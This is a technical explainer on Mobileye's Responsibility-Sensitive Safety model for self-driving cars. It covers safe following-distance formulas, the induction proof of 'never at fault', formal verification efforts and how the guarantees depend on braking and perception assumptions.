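# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and guarantees that hold only if perception is correct

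## What a conditional safety guarantee is and where RSS came from

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving. Mobileye, an Israeli company then owned by Intel that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published it in 2017. The model consists of formulas for the distance a car should keep from other road users and rules for what the car must do when it gets too close. Its main result is a theorem that a car following the rules never causes a collision. One of the theorem's assumptions is that the car has an accurate description of its surroundings. Cars get that description from software that interprets data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and this software sometimes makes mistakes.

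### Perception, driving policy and control

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, divides the work of an autonomous machine into sensing, planning and acting, as robotics engineers commonly do. Perception turns sensor data into a description of which objects are in the scene, where they are and how fast they are moving. Driving policy uses this description to choose the next manoeuvre, such as following, overtaking or giving way. Control turns the manoeuvre into steering and braking commands. The paper mostly leaves control aside, on the grounds that control theory already handles it well.

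*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) contrasts the modular pipeline with end-to-end designs, in which a learned system goes from sensor data to driving decisions without those separate stages. In September 2026, Mobileye still described separate layers for perception, planning, decision-making and control in its system, and called RSS foundational to the safety of its cars (Mobileye, 2026). The division matters for the proof because the RSS formulas take as inputs positions and speeds that something else has to produce.

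On its page about safety methodology, Mobileye argues that perception errors and policy errors are different in kind. Either there is a car ahead or there isn't. Two people looking at the scene would agree, so engineers can count how often the software gets it wrong. Whether to give way at a junction is a matter of judgement, and the most cautious answer isn't always the best one: on a street lined with parked cars, the safest speed is a crawl that no human driver would keep to and that would block traffic. Mobileye therefore sets separate targets, in terms of mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of operating hours from one failure to the next. For perception it wants the MTBF as high as possible. For driving policy it wants no failures at all, and RSS is its means to that end. (Its case that perception is reliable enough is a separate argument, with its own assumptions.)

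### What "if the assumptions hold" buys

Suppose a cook is making a meal for a guest with a nut allergy. The cook reads the label on every ingredient and uses only those whose labels don't list nuts. A one-line proof shows that if the labels are right, the dish contains no nuts. Then a supplier mislabels a jar of sauce, and the guest falls ill. The cook followed the procedure correctly, and the proof is still valid, because it covers only correctly labelled food.

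This is a conditional guarantee: a proof that a system is safe if stated assumptions are true. It does put a limit on the risk. If a violation can happen only when some assumption is false, then

Pr(violation) ≤ Pr(at least one assumption is false).

The proof doesn't show how often labels are wrong, so someone has to inspect the suppliers to find out. Poisonings can also be rarer than wrong labels, since a mislabelled jar may sit on the shelf and harm nobody. The proof lets the kitchen replace the question "how often will this kitchen poison someone?" with an easier one, "how often are labels wrong?".

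RSS has the same structure. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the model for computer scientists, Hasuo (2022) describes each rule as a pair made up of a condition that software can check from current positions and speeds, and a proper response, usually braking after a set response time. The theorem for the rule is that if the condition holds now and the car carries out the response from now on, no collision follows. This is useful to engineers because it lets them check a claim about the future by measuring present conditions.

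The guarantee assumes that other road users keep to their side of the rules and that nothing too strange happens. Hasuo's example of a strange event is a comet that hits the car in front and stops it dead. The guarantee also assumes correct measurements, because checking safety with RSS requires them as well as the physics (*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, 2019). Hasuo lists wrong perceived values among the matters that still need research.

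### Thirty billion miles

Mobileye argued for a proof because measuring safety by driving cars and counting crashes would take too many miles. Human driving causes roughly one death per million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed that society would accept self-driving cars only at a rate a thousand times lower, 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure they took by analogy from airbags and aviation. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take roughly 10⁹ hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

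Even this overstates what the test can show. The paper proves that if a car has an accident with probability p in any given hour, the chance of no accident in 1/p hours is at least e⁻², or about 14%. For small p, the actual chance is close to 37%. So a car with an accident rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target, could easily finish 100 million hours without an accident, and its record would look the same as that of a car that never crashes.

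Software updates also complicate testing, because other drivers react to what a self-driving car does. A new driving policy creates situations that the old one never met, and recordings of the old policy can't show how people would have responded to the new one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that any change to the planning software, even to a single line, produces a new system whose test miles must be counted from zero. They argue that a simulator doesn't solve this problem, because it could predict one policy's accident rate perfectly and still not show how people react to an odd manoeuvre that only the next policy makes. The problem mostly doesn't apply to perception, because engineers can run new perception software on old recordings.

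Kalra and Paddock shared Mobileye's worry about mileage. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, they estimated that demonstrating reliability would require hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing test fleets tens or hundreds of years.

How convincing the argument is depends heavily on the target. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is less than 1% of 30 billion. It was nonetheless enough for Waymo to report 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a statistically significant difference. Driving can evidently establish that a fleet is much safer than people are, at least for crashes that are common enough to count. It can't establish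 10⁻⁹. (A strict reader of the 2017 paper would add that a fleet's total pools miles from many versions of the software.)

Mobileye has moved away from relying entirely on one very small failure rate. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require the whole system to fail no more often than human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risk. This makes the mileage requirement in the 2017 argument less daunting, but does not affect that argument's point about software changes.

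### Never at fault, which is less than never crashing

RSS aims to ensure that a car does not cause accidents, though it may still be in them. The paper first considers a stronger standard, absolute safety, under which an action is safe if no accident can follow it. No driver can meet that standard. If a car is in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides, it can't avoid a crash when the driver on the left swerves into it. It also can't be sure of never being in that position unless it stays parked.

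To make "cause" precise, RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the distance to another road user is below a safe distance given by a formula. Each party must then make a proper response, and whoever failed to do so before a collision is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend these rules to capture common-sense human judgement, but they say the rules do not formalise legal blame, so a court could decide differently.

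A manufacturer's definition of fault invites suspicion, and Mobileye was open about its own interest in how fault is defined. Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reports the view of Amnon Shashua, the company's chief executive, that accidents with self-driving cars are inevitable and that suppliers and car makers will be held liable. He argues that the industry therefore needs a model that makes blame clear. But the rules are stricter than they would need to be if they only protected companies from liability. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) describes a self-driving car that has a green light while a vehicle that ran the red blocks the junction. The self-driving car has the right of way, but under RSS it is still at fault if it drives into the other vehicle. RSS also lets a car break a traffic law, for example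 by crossing a solid line, if doing so avoids a collision and causes no other crash.

A passenger can be hurt when a reckless driver hits their car from the side, but the theorem's guarantee still holds because their car was not at fault. Waymo's figures, by contrast, include crashes regardless of who caused them. "Never at fault" would mean "no accidents" only if every road user followed RSS and every assumption held, an outcome that the 2017 paper calls utopia.

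Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set themselves three design goals:

- **Sound.** The model's verdicts should agree with how people judge careful driving.
- **Useful.** The resulting policy should be agile enough for real traffic. A rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust would be careful, and in most places the car would never get over.
- **Efficiently verifiable.** It should be possible to prove that a given car follows the model. The difficulty is what they call butterfly effects, in which a harmless-looking action now leads through a chain of events to a crash that is the car's fault. They designed the definitions so that checks on the short-term future are enough to rule this out.

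Soundness trades off against usefulness, because the more bad behaviour a car allows for in others, the more timidly it has to drive.

The content of the model comes from five rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

1. Don't hit someone from behind. Learner drivers get this as the two-second rule; RSS replaces it with a formula.
2. Don't cut in recklessly. A car that moves sideways must leave others enough room to respond.
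3. Right of way is given, not taken. This is the rule behind the red-light example.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited, because a child may be standing behind the parked van.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

An earlier version of the paper had only four rules. It lacked the general duty to avoid a crash when possible, but it already required a car with a green light to brake if it had time. The rules are informal, and the mathematics turns each one into distances and responses for particular situations on the road.

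### Safety filters and control barrier functions

Mobileye plans to use RSS in humanoid robots as well as cars. When Mobileye (2026) announced in January that it was buying Mentee Robotics, which develops humanoids, it named RSS among the technologies that would provide a foundation for their safe behaviour. Robotics already has conditional guarantees, many of which involve a safety filter, software that checks a robot's intended action and changes it if it would break a constraint. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the basic arrangement, in which the filter takes the current state and a desired command and outputs a safe command. RSS can also be used in this way. Hasuo describes a design in which a complex controller drives the car until an RSS condition is about to fail, then a simpler controller takes over and carries out the proper response.

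A common way to build a filter is with a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state such that h ≥ 0 in every state that counts as safe and h < 0 elsewhere. The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set h is large, so the right-hand side is very negative and the robot may approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, and the robot may not go any further. To count as a control barrier function, h must leave the robot at least one available action that meets the condition in every state. Among the actions that do, the filter picks the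 one closest to what the robot had planned.

Take a robot that rolls towards a wall and must stay at least half a metre away. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, let h = d − 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v. With the simple choice α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the condition works out to

v ≤ d − 0.5.

Say the robot plans to move at 1 metre per second. Three metres from the wall the limit is 2.5, and the filter does nothing. From 1.5 metres inward it starts to slow the robot down. At 1 metre the robot may do half a metre per second, and at half a metre it must stop. Should a bump push it to 0.4 metres, the limit becomes −0.1, so the robot has to back away. (The example assumes that the robot can set its speed directly. If the command is a force, it doesn't appear in dh/dt at all, and engineers need a more elaborate version of the method.)

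*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual guarantee that if the robot starts in the safe set, it stays there at all later times. The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are right and that d is the true distance to the wall.

In newer systems, the constraint may come from a learned model. For instance, a vision-language model (which takes images and text and answers in text) might mark the laptop in a picture of a kitchen as something to keep a full cup away from. The guarantee then has the same form as the one in RSS, because the proof covers only the constraint that the filter receives. The cup is guaranteed to stay clear of the laptop only if the model has marked the laptop in the right place.

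## How RSS sets a safe distance and proves the car is not at fault

RSS starts with a simple case in which two cars drive one behind the other in a single lane, without steering or reversing. It gives a formula for the gap the rear car needs so that it never hits the front one, and most of the model reuses the reasoning behind that formula.

### The safe distance, term by term

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the safe following distance from the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can during its response time, then brakes at only a moderate rate until it stops. The distance is safe if the cars don't collide under these conditions.

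Write v for the rear car's speed, u for the front car's speed and ρ for the response time. Let a be the rear car's maximum acceleration, b the braking rate that the rear car must at least reach once it responds, and B the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. The two fractions are braking distances. A car that brakes at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b).

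Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vρ | Ground the rear car covers during the response time at its original speed | 10 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra ground it covers because it is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance from the new speed, 21 m/s | 55.125 m |
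| −u²/(2B) | The front car's braking distance, which counts in the rear car's favour | −25 m |

The total is about 40.4 m. At 20 m/s that is two seconds of driving, which matches the learner's two-second rule, but at 30 m/s the formula gives 79.1 m, or 2.6 seconds, because braking distances grow with the square of the speed. More than half of the 40.4 m comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car will. If both braked at 4 m/s², 15.4 m would be enough. The safe distance also depends on the front car's speed. At 20 m/s, the rear car needs 65.4 m behind a stationary car but only 9.1 m behind one doing 30 m/s.

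The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. Couldn't they collide earlier? They can't, because the front car brakes harder. Subtract the front car's speed from the rear car's. During the response time this difference rises, since one car is accelerating and the other braking. It goes on rising afterwards, since b is smaller than B, and once the front car has stopped only the rear car is still moving. So the gap can go from widening to shrinking, but never from shrinking to widening. It must be smallest either at the very start or when the rear car stops, and checking those two moments covers everything in between. Hasuo sets out the argument as four cases and points out that it depends on b being smaller than B. (Koopman and colleagues found a braking edge case that turns on this.)

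Nobody can tell from behind how hard another car can brake, so B is a policy choice as much as a measurement. If B is very high, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. If it is too low, some real cars will brake harder than B, and the proof will not cover them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, possibly with different values for robots and for people, and response time is an obvious candidate for such a difference. Hasuo quotes an example from the literature with a response time of 0.3 s and the same acceleration and braking rates as above, which would cut the safe distance from 40.4 m to 34.1 m.

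### Dangerous situations and the proper response

The danger threshold is the moment when the gap falls below the safe distance and the situation becomes dangerous. From that moment both cars have duties, which together make up the proper response:

- The rear car may do anything during the response time as long as it doesn't accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it comes to a stop while the situation is still dangerous, it must not set off.
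- The front car must not brake harder than B.

"Dangerous" here means that the spare room has run out, so the rear car has to start responding now to avoid a collision in the worst case. A crash need not be close. Two cars 40 metres apart at 20 m/s are in a dangerous situation by this definition, though their passengers probably wouldn't notice anything.

In the worked example, say the gap is exactly 40.375 m when the front car slams on its brakes. The front car stops 2.5 seconds later and 25 m further on. The rear car speeds up to 21 m/s during its half second, brakes for 5.25 seconds and stops after 65.375 m, with its front bumper just touching the other car. (The proof strictly needs a hair more than the minimum.)

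### The proof by induction

The distance formula covers one emergency, but a car may enter and leave dangerous situations many times a day for years. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use induction to cover the whole drive. They divide it into stretches and show that each one contains no collision and ends in a situation that isn't dangerous.

1. Before the rear car first moves off, it can't have hit anyone from behind. The proper response forbids it to set off in a dangerous situation, so at the moment it does set off the situation is safe.
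2. Now suppose that all has gone well up to some safe moment. Look for the next time at which the situation becomes dangerous. If there isn't one, there will never be a collision, because two cars have to be dangerously close before they can touch.
3. If there is one, the gap at that time has only just reached the safe distance. The rear car carries out the proper response. By the distance formula, it can't hit the front car before either the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped.
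4. If the gap is safe again, the stretch ends there. If the rear car has stopped, it waits, and the stretch ends when it next sets off, which it may do only in a safe situation. Either way the argument goes back to step 2.

This is how RSS gets rid of butterfly effects. No step requires looking further ahead than a single braking manoeuvre, so the car's computer can check compliance by comparing the current gap with the current safe distance.

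The braking step requires the rear car to begin its response when the gap crosses the threshold. If its sensors overestimate the gap, it will respond late even though its software follows the rules perfectly. The step also requires the gap to shrink gradually. This holds in a single lane, but a car that cuts in from the next lane suddenly creates a much shorter gap, so the model also needs rules for sideways movement.

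### One road user at a time

Under RSS, the car works out its proper response to each nearby road user separately. Along the lane, each response sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car keeps to the lowest limit. Suppose the car ahead is too close, which sets a limit of −4 m/s², while another car further off is at a safe distance and leaves the limit at +2 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this pairwise approach a star-shape calculation. With ten road users nearby, the car makes ten small checks, whereas a joint plan would have to consider all ten together.

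The method works because no proper response ever requires a car to speed up. The paper gives the example of adding a rule that a front car must accelerate a little when another car approaches fast from behind. A car with a tailgater behind it and a braking car ahead would then have to accelerate and brake at the same time. To resolve the conflict, its computer would have to account for all the vehicles at once, and the proof, which covers one pair of vehicles at a time, would no longer apply.

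RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. If another driver isn't making the proper response, and a collision will follow unless that driver does something different, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking harder. RSS allows the manoeuvre only if it is consistent with the car's proper responses to everyone else. For example, the car may swerve into another lane only if that lane is empty.

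### Sideways movement and right of way

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS measures both distances relative to the lane, so a car that follows a bend doesn't count as moving sideways. The safe sideways distance assumes a similar worst case, in which both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake their sideways movement until it stops. They must still be at least a small margin apart at the end, because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

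RSS calls a situation dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both unsafe, a definition that *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Two cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, but this is harmless while their sideways distance is safe. If one of them drifts towards the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, and the drifting car has to stop drifting. The other car has no sideways movement to brake, so if they collide, only the drifting car is at fault (unless the other had a legal way to avoid the crash and didn't take it). When one car closes in on another in the same lane, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last, and the rear car has to brake.

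Cars that meet head-on must both brake. With the numbers from the worked example and the same braking rate for both, each car needs 65.4 m to stop, so the safe distance is about 131 m. RSS lets the car in its own lane brake more gently than the car on the wrong side, which makes the safe distance longer.

Junctions are harder because the two routes point in different directions. Seen from the main road, a car coming up to a stop sign on a side road appears to be rushing in sideways, and the rules so far would make main-road traffic slow down for it. RSS therefore gives routes priority. At a junction it counts the lengthwise distance as safe if any one of these holds:

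- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route.
- One car is ahead, meaning nearer to the place where the routes cross, and the car behind can stop in time even if the one ahead brakes hard.
- The two cars can't reach the same point at the same time, however they accelerate and brake within the limits.

RSS uses its rule about the car ahead to express "right of way is given, not taken" mathematically. If a car pulls out of a side road early enough for the main-road car to stop, the main-road car must stop, and under RSS it is wholly at fault if it doesn't. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the model to a US government list of crash types, concedes that people would often put some blame on the car that pulled out. It answers that RSS never clears a self-driving car that human judgement would blame. This is true when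 the self-driving car is on the main road. But Mobileye also says that a self-driving car without priority may merge assertively under the same rule. If it does so and a human driver on the main road fails to brake, RSS clears the self-driving car, even though Mobileye accepts that many people would put some of the blame on it.

### Pedestrians and hidden road users

RSS applies the same ideas to pedestrians with different numbers. On a residential street, it assumes that someone standing still could set off in a straight line in any direction. With a response time of half a second, and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, they could cover 25 cm while speeding up and another 25 cm while stopping, so a car must be able to stay out of a circle of radius 50 cm around them. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give about 15 m with the same parameters, but the formula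 yields about 5 m. Where pedestrians have a red light, cars have priority and needn't slow down for a person waiting at the kerb, but if the person steps out while a car can still stop, the car must stop.

The ordinary rules don't help with a person the car can't see. They apply from an object's exposure time, which is the first moment at which nothing blocks the view of it. Before then, the most careful policy would be to assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. But the car could then never pull out past the corner of a building, because at some speed a hidden car would arrive just in time to hit it.

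Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead let the car make two reasonable assumptions about hidden road users:

- They aren't moving unreasonably fast. The limits depend on the place and on who has priority, and they cover sideways speed too. A car that passes a line of parked vehicles may assume that no hidden pedestrian is about to dart out.
- They aren't in a situation that could have arisen only because someone failed to make a proper response. A car on a motorway needn't plan for a stationary vehicle hidden just in front of the car it is following, because that car ought to have been braking already.

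Within those limits, the car must allow for anything that might be hidden. It must also not drive unreasonably fast where others can't see it.

The assumption about improper responses greatly shortens the required following distance. With the parameters of the worked example, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs to stay 79 m behind the car ahead. Without the assumption, it would need about 135 m to be safe from a stationary vehicle hidden by the car ahead.

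The speed assumption is harder to accept, since children do run out from behind parked cars. In Mobileye's example, the camera first sees the child when the car is 0.3 m away. To be sure of stopping, the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, which is slower than walking. Mobileye considers this too defensive and proposes that a car driving at a reasonable speed is not at fault if it meets two conditions. First, it did not accelerate during the response time and then braked until it stopped or hit the child. Second, its average speed between the exposure time and the collision was lower than the child's.

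Mobileye's later rule is stricter than the one in the 2017 paper. Suppose a car doing 30 km/h hits a child running at 10 km/h, a moment after the child appears. This may be the crash that people care about most. Under the later rule, the car is at fault because its average speed was well above the child's. Under the 2017 rule, it could assume that nobody would run out, and it seems not to be at fault as long as it responded properly once the child was visible.

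### What exactly the theorem establishes

RSS defines fault as failing to make the proper response, so a car that always makes it is, by definition, never at fault. The same would be true of any set of rules, however poor. The substantive claim is that where all road users can see each other, a collision between two of them means that at least one broke the rules.

The single-lane result is stronger because it doesn't use the word "fault". A rear car that complies will not hit the front car, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse.

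Mobileye promises in its guide to crash types that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". The theorem supports this if "cause" means "fail to make the proper response", and it covers only encounters between road users. The government's list of crash types covers 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles, but Mobileye leaves out the types in which a car simply loses control, breaks down or hits a stationary object.

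Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove the utopia result, that there are no collisions if everybody complies. For roads whose lanes run alongside each other they use the same induction as before, applied to every pair of cars. Hidden road users complicate matters, because the rules let a car ignore some of what might be there. The paper gets round this with another induction, on the distance between two road users:

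1. Two road users 10 cm apart can certainly see each other.
2. Take two that are further apart, and suppose a third blocks the view between them. The third is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so the induction already guarantees that it responds properly to both, and they to it.
3. The hidden situation is then not one of the unreasonable ones that the rules let them ignore. Each must respond to the other just as if it could see it.

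The proof has a gap because it assumes that whatever blocks the view is another road user, while the paper's first example is a building or a fence. The speed assumption probably fills the gap. If everyone complies, nobody approaches a blind corner unreasonably fast, so everyone has to allow for whoever is behind it. The paper doesn't spell out this step.

The paper acknowledges that when someone breaks the rules, a blocked view can lead to a collision for which neither party is clearly responsible. For example, a car is following another on a motorway at a safe distance, and a third car, hidden from it, is standing still further ahead. At the last moment, the middle car swerves round the stationary one. The following car can't swerve because there is a vehicle alongside, so it hits the stationary car. The following car is not at fault. It kept to the rules, since it could assume that the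 car in front was responding properly to whatever lay ahead. The middle car was not responding properly, but it wasn't part of the collision, so no one else is clearly at fault either.

### What computers have checked

The original proofs were done with pen and paper. In 2022 Hasuo noted that software still could not check the existing proofs of RSS rules, and that human errors in them are easy to imagine when the driving scenarios are complicated.

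Hasuo also restated the theory in a form that suits formal logic. Each RSS rule pairs a condition with a response and has its own safety proof. A drive complies with a list of these rules if, at every moment, either the condition of some rule holds or the car is carrying out a response that it began while that rule's condition held. A drive that complies contains no collision. Each proof assumes that other road users act responsibly, so someone must also show that the car's own response is responsible, so that others can assume the same of it. Hasuo argues this second part informally because the five common-sense rules are informal. Covering a whole drive is hard in practice, because the list needs a rule for every moment and each kind of scenario needs its own rule and proof.

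Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, gave a machine-checked proof for driving along a lane. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. In their model, both cars may choose any acceleration within the limits while the distance is safe, and must make the proper response when it isn't. They proved that no sequence of choices ends in a collision. The proof depends on a condition that stays true throughout the drive: if both cars braked from now on, each at its own rate, the rear car would stop no further along than the front car. In the worked example, this condition alone requires a gap of 25 m, and the response time adds the other 15.4 m.

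Strauss and Mitsch proved the same for cars that meet head-on, though they used one minimum braking rate for both cars where RSS has two. They also proved that the safe distances are as short as possible. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision, so an engineer who finds 40.4 m too long has to change the assumptions. They left the sideways rule for later. A car has to stop and change gear before it can reverse, but it can switch from drifting left to drifting right without stopping, so the lengthwise proofs don't carry over easily.

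Their work also produced a monitor, a program that compares the cars' behavior with the proof's assumptions. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for a time step after it should have begun the proper response. The monitor flagged the violation at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the collision that followed.

Hasuo's group has tried to cover more kinds of traffic. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) studied one junction scenario, a car turning across oncoming traffic, and one response, braking as hard as possible. They were motivated partly by a report that a simulated car had driven dangerously at a junction even with an RSS software library as a safeguard, because the library essentially applied the rule for one car following another. Their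 program worked backwards from the states in which both cars are in the crossing area. With a few hints from its users, it took a couple of minutes to derive a condition under which braking is safe.

They then tested the condition in 23,328 simulations, eight for each of 2,916 starting states. The condition held in 2,296 of the starting states, and none of those led to a collision. It failed in the other 620, of which 558 led to a collision in at least one simulation. Only the remaining 62 were false alarms, which suggests that proving a car safe needn't make it excessively cautious.

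In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) studied a design that switches between a complex controller and a simple one that carries out the proper response. They proved it safe for a car that has to cross traffic and stop on the hard shoulder. One rule gets the car to its stopping place, assuming the other cars hold their speed. If they don't, the car falls back on the ordinary distance rule. It may then miss the stopping place, but it still avoids a collision.

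*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) models parts of the same manoeuvre with Event-B, a method that builds up a model in stages with a proof at each. Attempting the proof showed when the handover has to happen. The complex controller must hand over as soon as two more control cycles of full acceleration could break the condition, because switching takes time and checking only one cycle ahead would be too late.

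*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses the RSS rules in a logic of obligations and permissions, so one can work out what they imply without the equations of motion. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof that a car in a single lane avoids collisions with a car ahead or behind, as long as a crash isn't already unavoidable at the start.

None of these projects checks the general sideways rule, the pedestrian rules or the rules for hidden road users. Those rules, and the utopia result that depends on them, still rest on the reasoning in the 2017 paper. A proof checker would have rejected that reasoning because it is missing a step about buildings.

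## What the proof assumes about brakes, roads and other drivers

A car that measured every gap and speed perfectly could still hit the car in front, because the safe-distance formula also relies on four assumptions about what the two cars will do next. These are the rear car's response time ρ, its acceleration limit a, its minimum braking rate b and the front car's hardest braking B. A manufacturer can design and test its own car to keep to ρ, a and b, at least on a known road, but it can't do the same for B, which depends on someone else's car.

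### The price of a safer assumption

Wrong assumptions about braking can lead to a collision even when the sensors make no mistake. In the worked example, both cars were travelling at 20 m/s and the safe distance was 40.4 m. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when RSS assumed at most 8, its stopping distance is 5 m shorter than assumed, and a rear car that does only what the rules require hits it at about 23 km/h. If instead the rear car's brakes manage only 3 m/s² when RSS assumed at least 4, the collision happens at 38 km/h.

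*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a follow-up paper by the inventors of RSS, adds brake failures, software bugs and acts of God to the causes of accidents that RSS can't remove. It estimates that such failures, including sensing errors, would affect fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, but it doesn't measure the rate.

Raising B as a precaution makes the model sounder but lengthens the required gap. The last column below shows how many cars per hour a lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the safe distance.

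| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe distance at 20 m/s | Cars per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

With no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary. A car with a 40.4 m gap ahead would then have to slow from 72 km/h to about 55 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic couldn't flow normally under this assumption.

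### A collision halfway through braking

In 2019 Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk of Edge Case Research and Jack Weast of Intel published *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, part of a joint project to check RSS from outside Mobileye. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the research. The researchers confirmed the following-distance formula for common situations, but they also found collisions in their modelling that the formula doesn't account for.

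Swapping the brakes in the worked example makes the rear car brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The rear car then needs 37.8 m to stop and the front car needs 50 m. The formula gives a minimum gap of −12.2 m, which RSS replaces with zero, so any gap counts as safe.

If the rear car starts 1 m behind, the gap shrinks by 75 cm during the half-second response time, because the rear car is accelerating while the front car is already braking. By then the rear car is doing 21 m/s and the front car 18. The rear car now brakes harder than the front car, but it would need another 0.75 seconds to match its speed and would close a further 1.1 m in that time. The gap reaches zero about 0.6 seconds after the response time begins. In the calculation, the rear car's front end then overlaps the other car's rear by up to 0.9 m before the two separate and the rear car comes to rest safely behind.

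The proof of Lemma 2, which derives the formula, assumes that b is smaller than B, which excludes the case where the rear car has the better brakes. In that case the gap can shrink and then widen again, so checking it only at the start and at the final stop isn't enough. The definition of a safe distance is still correct, because it requires that the cars never collide. But the statement of the lemma omits the restriction on b, so an engineer who copied the formula could easily miss it.

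Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for a rear car that has the better brakes and is still the faster of the two when its response time ends. If w is the difference in speed at that moment, the gap must also be at least

(v − u)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² + w²/(2(b − B)).

In the example this comes to 1.9 m, and the car must keep whichever of the two distances is larger. The correction is small here and is never needed if B is set high. It would matter more for a car that adapted B to the vehicle ahead, such as a loaded lorry with weak brakes.

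### Friction, hills and worn tyres

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows b and B exactly, even for their own car. Tyres can brake only as hard as friction allows. On a descent at angle θ, with friction coefficient μ and gravitational acceleration g, the best possible braking rate is

g(μ cos θ − sin θ).

If μ is 0.5, as it might be on a wet road, a car on the flat can brake at up to 4.9 m/s². A 10% descent cuts this to 3.9 m/s², which is below the 4 m/s² in the worked example. Bends also reduce the available braking, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. At 20 m/s, a flat bend with a radius of 100 m requires 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Because the turning and braking forces act at right angles, this leaves 2.8 m/s² for braking.

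A slippery road weakens both cars' braking, but the effects don't cancel. If each car loses a quarter of its braking, the safe distance in the worked example rises from 40.4 m to 50.4 m. The two cars may also have different grip, and then the average condition of the road doesn't help in working out a safe distance. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

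A car's own brakes can fall short, for example because of overheating, a splash from a puddle, cold tyres or worn tread. The front car may brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted new brakes or stickier tyres. Most cars aren't built to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but this isn't a physical limit, since some materials have a friction coefficient above 1, so a rigorous proof would need a rule about which tyres people may fit.

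Assuming the worst conditions everywhere would make following distances impractically long. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a car following another, at a generous distance, into a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down and up the far side, then slides back and hits the follower, which can't stop either. Planning for that on a warm summer day would mean leaving a kilometre between cars.

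They also reject the opposite approach of putting probability distributions into the formulas, because it would give up much of the benefit of a proof. And they don't want engineers to pick a "worst" value when real conditions can sometimes be worse, since this hides the uncertainty.

### Small regions with strict bounds

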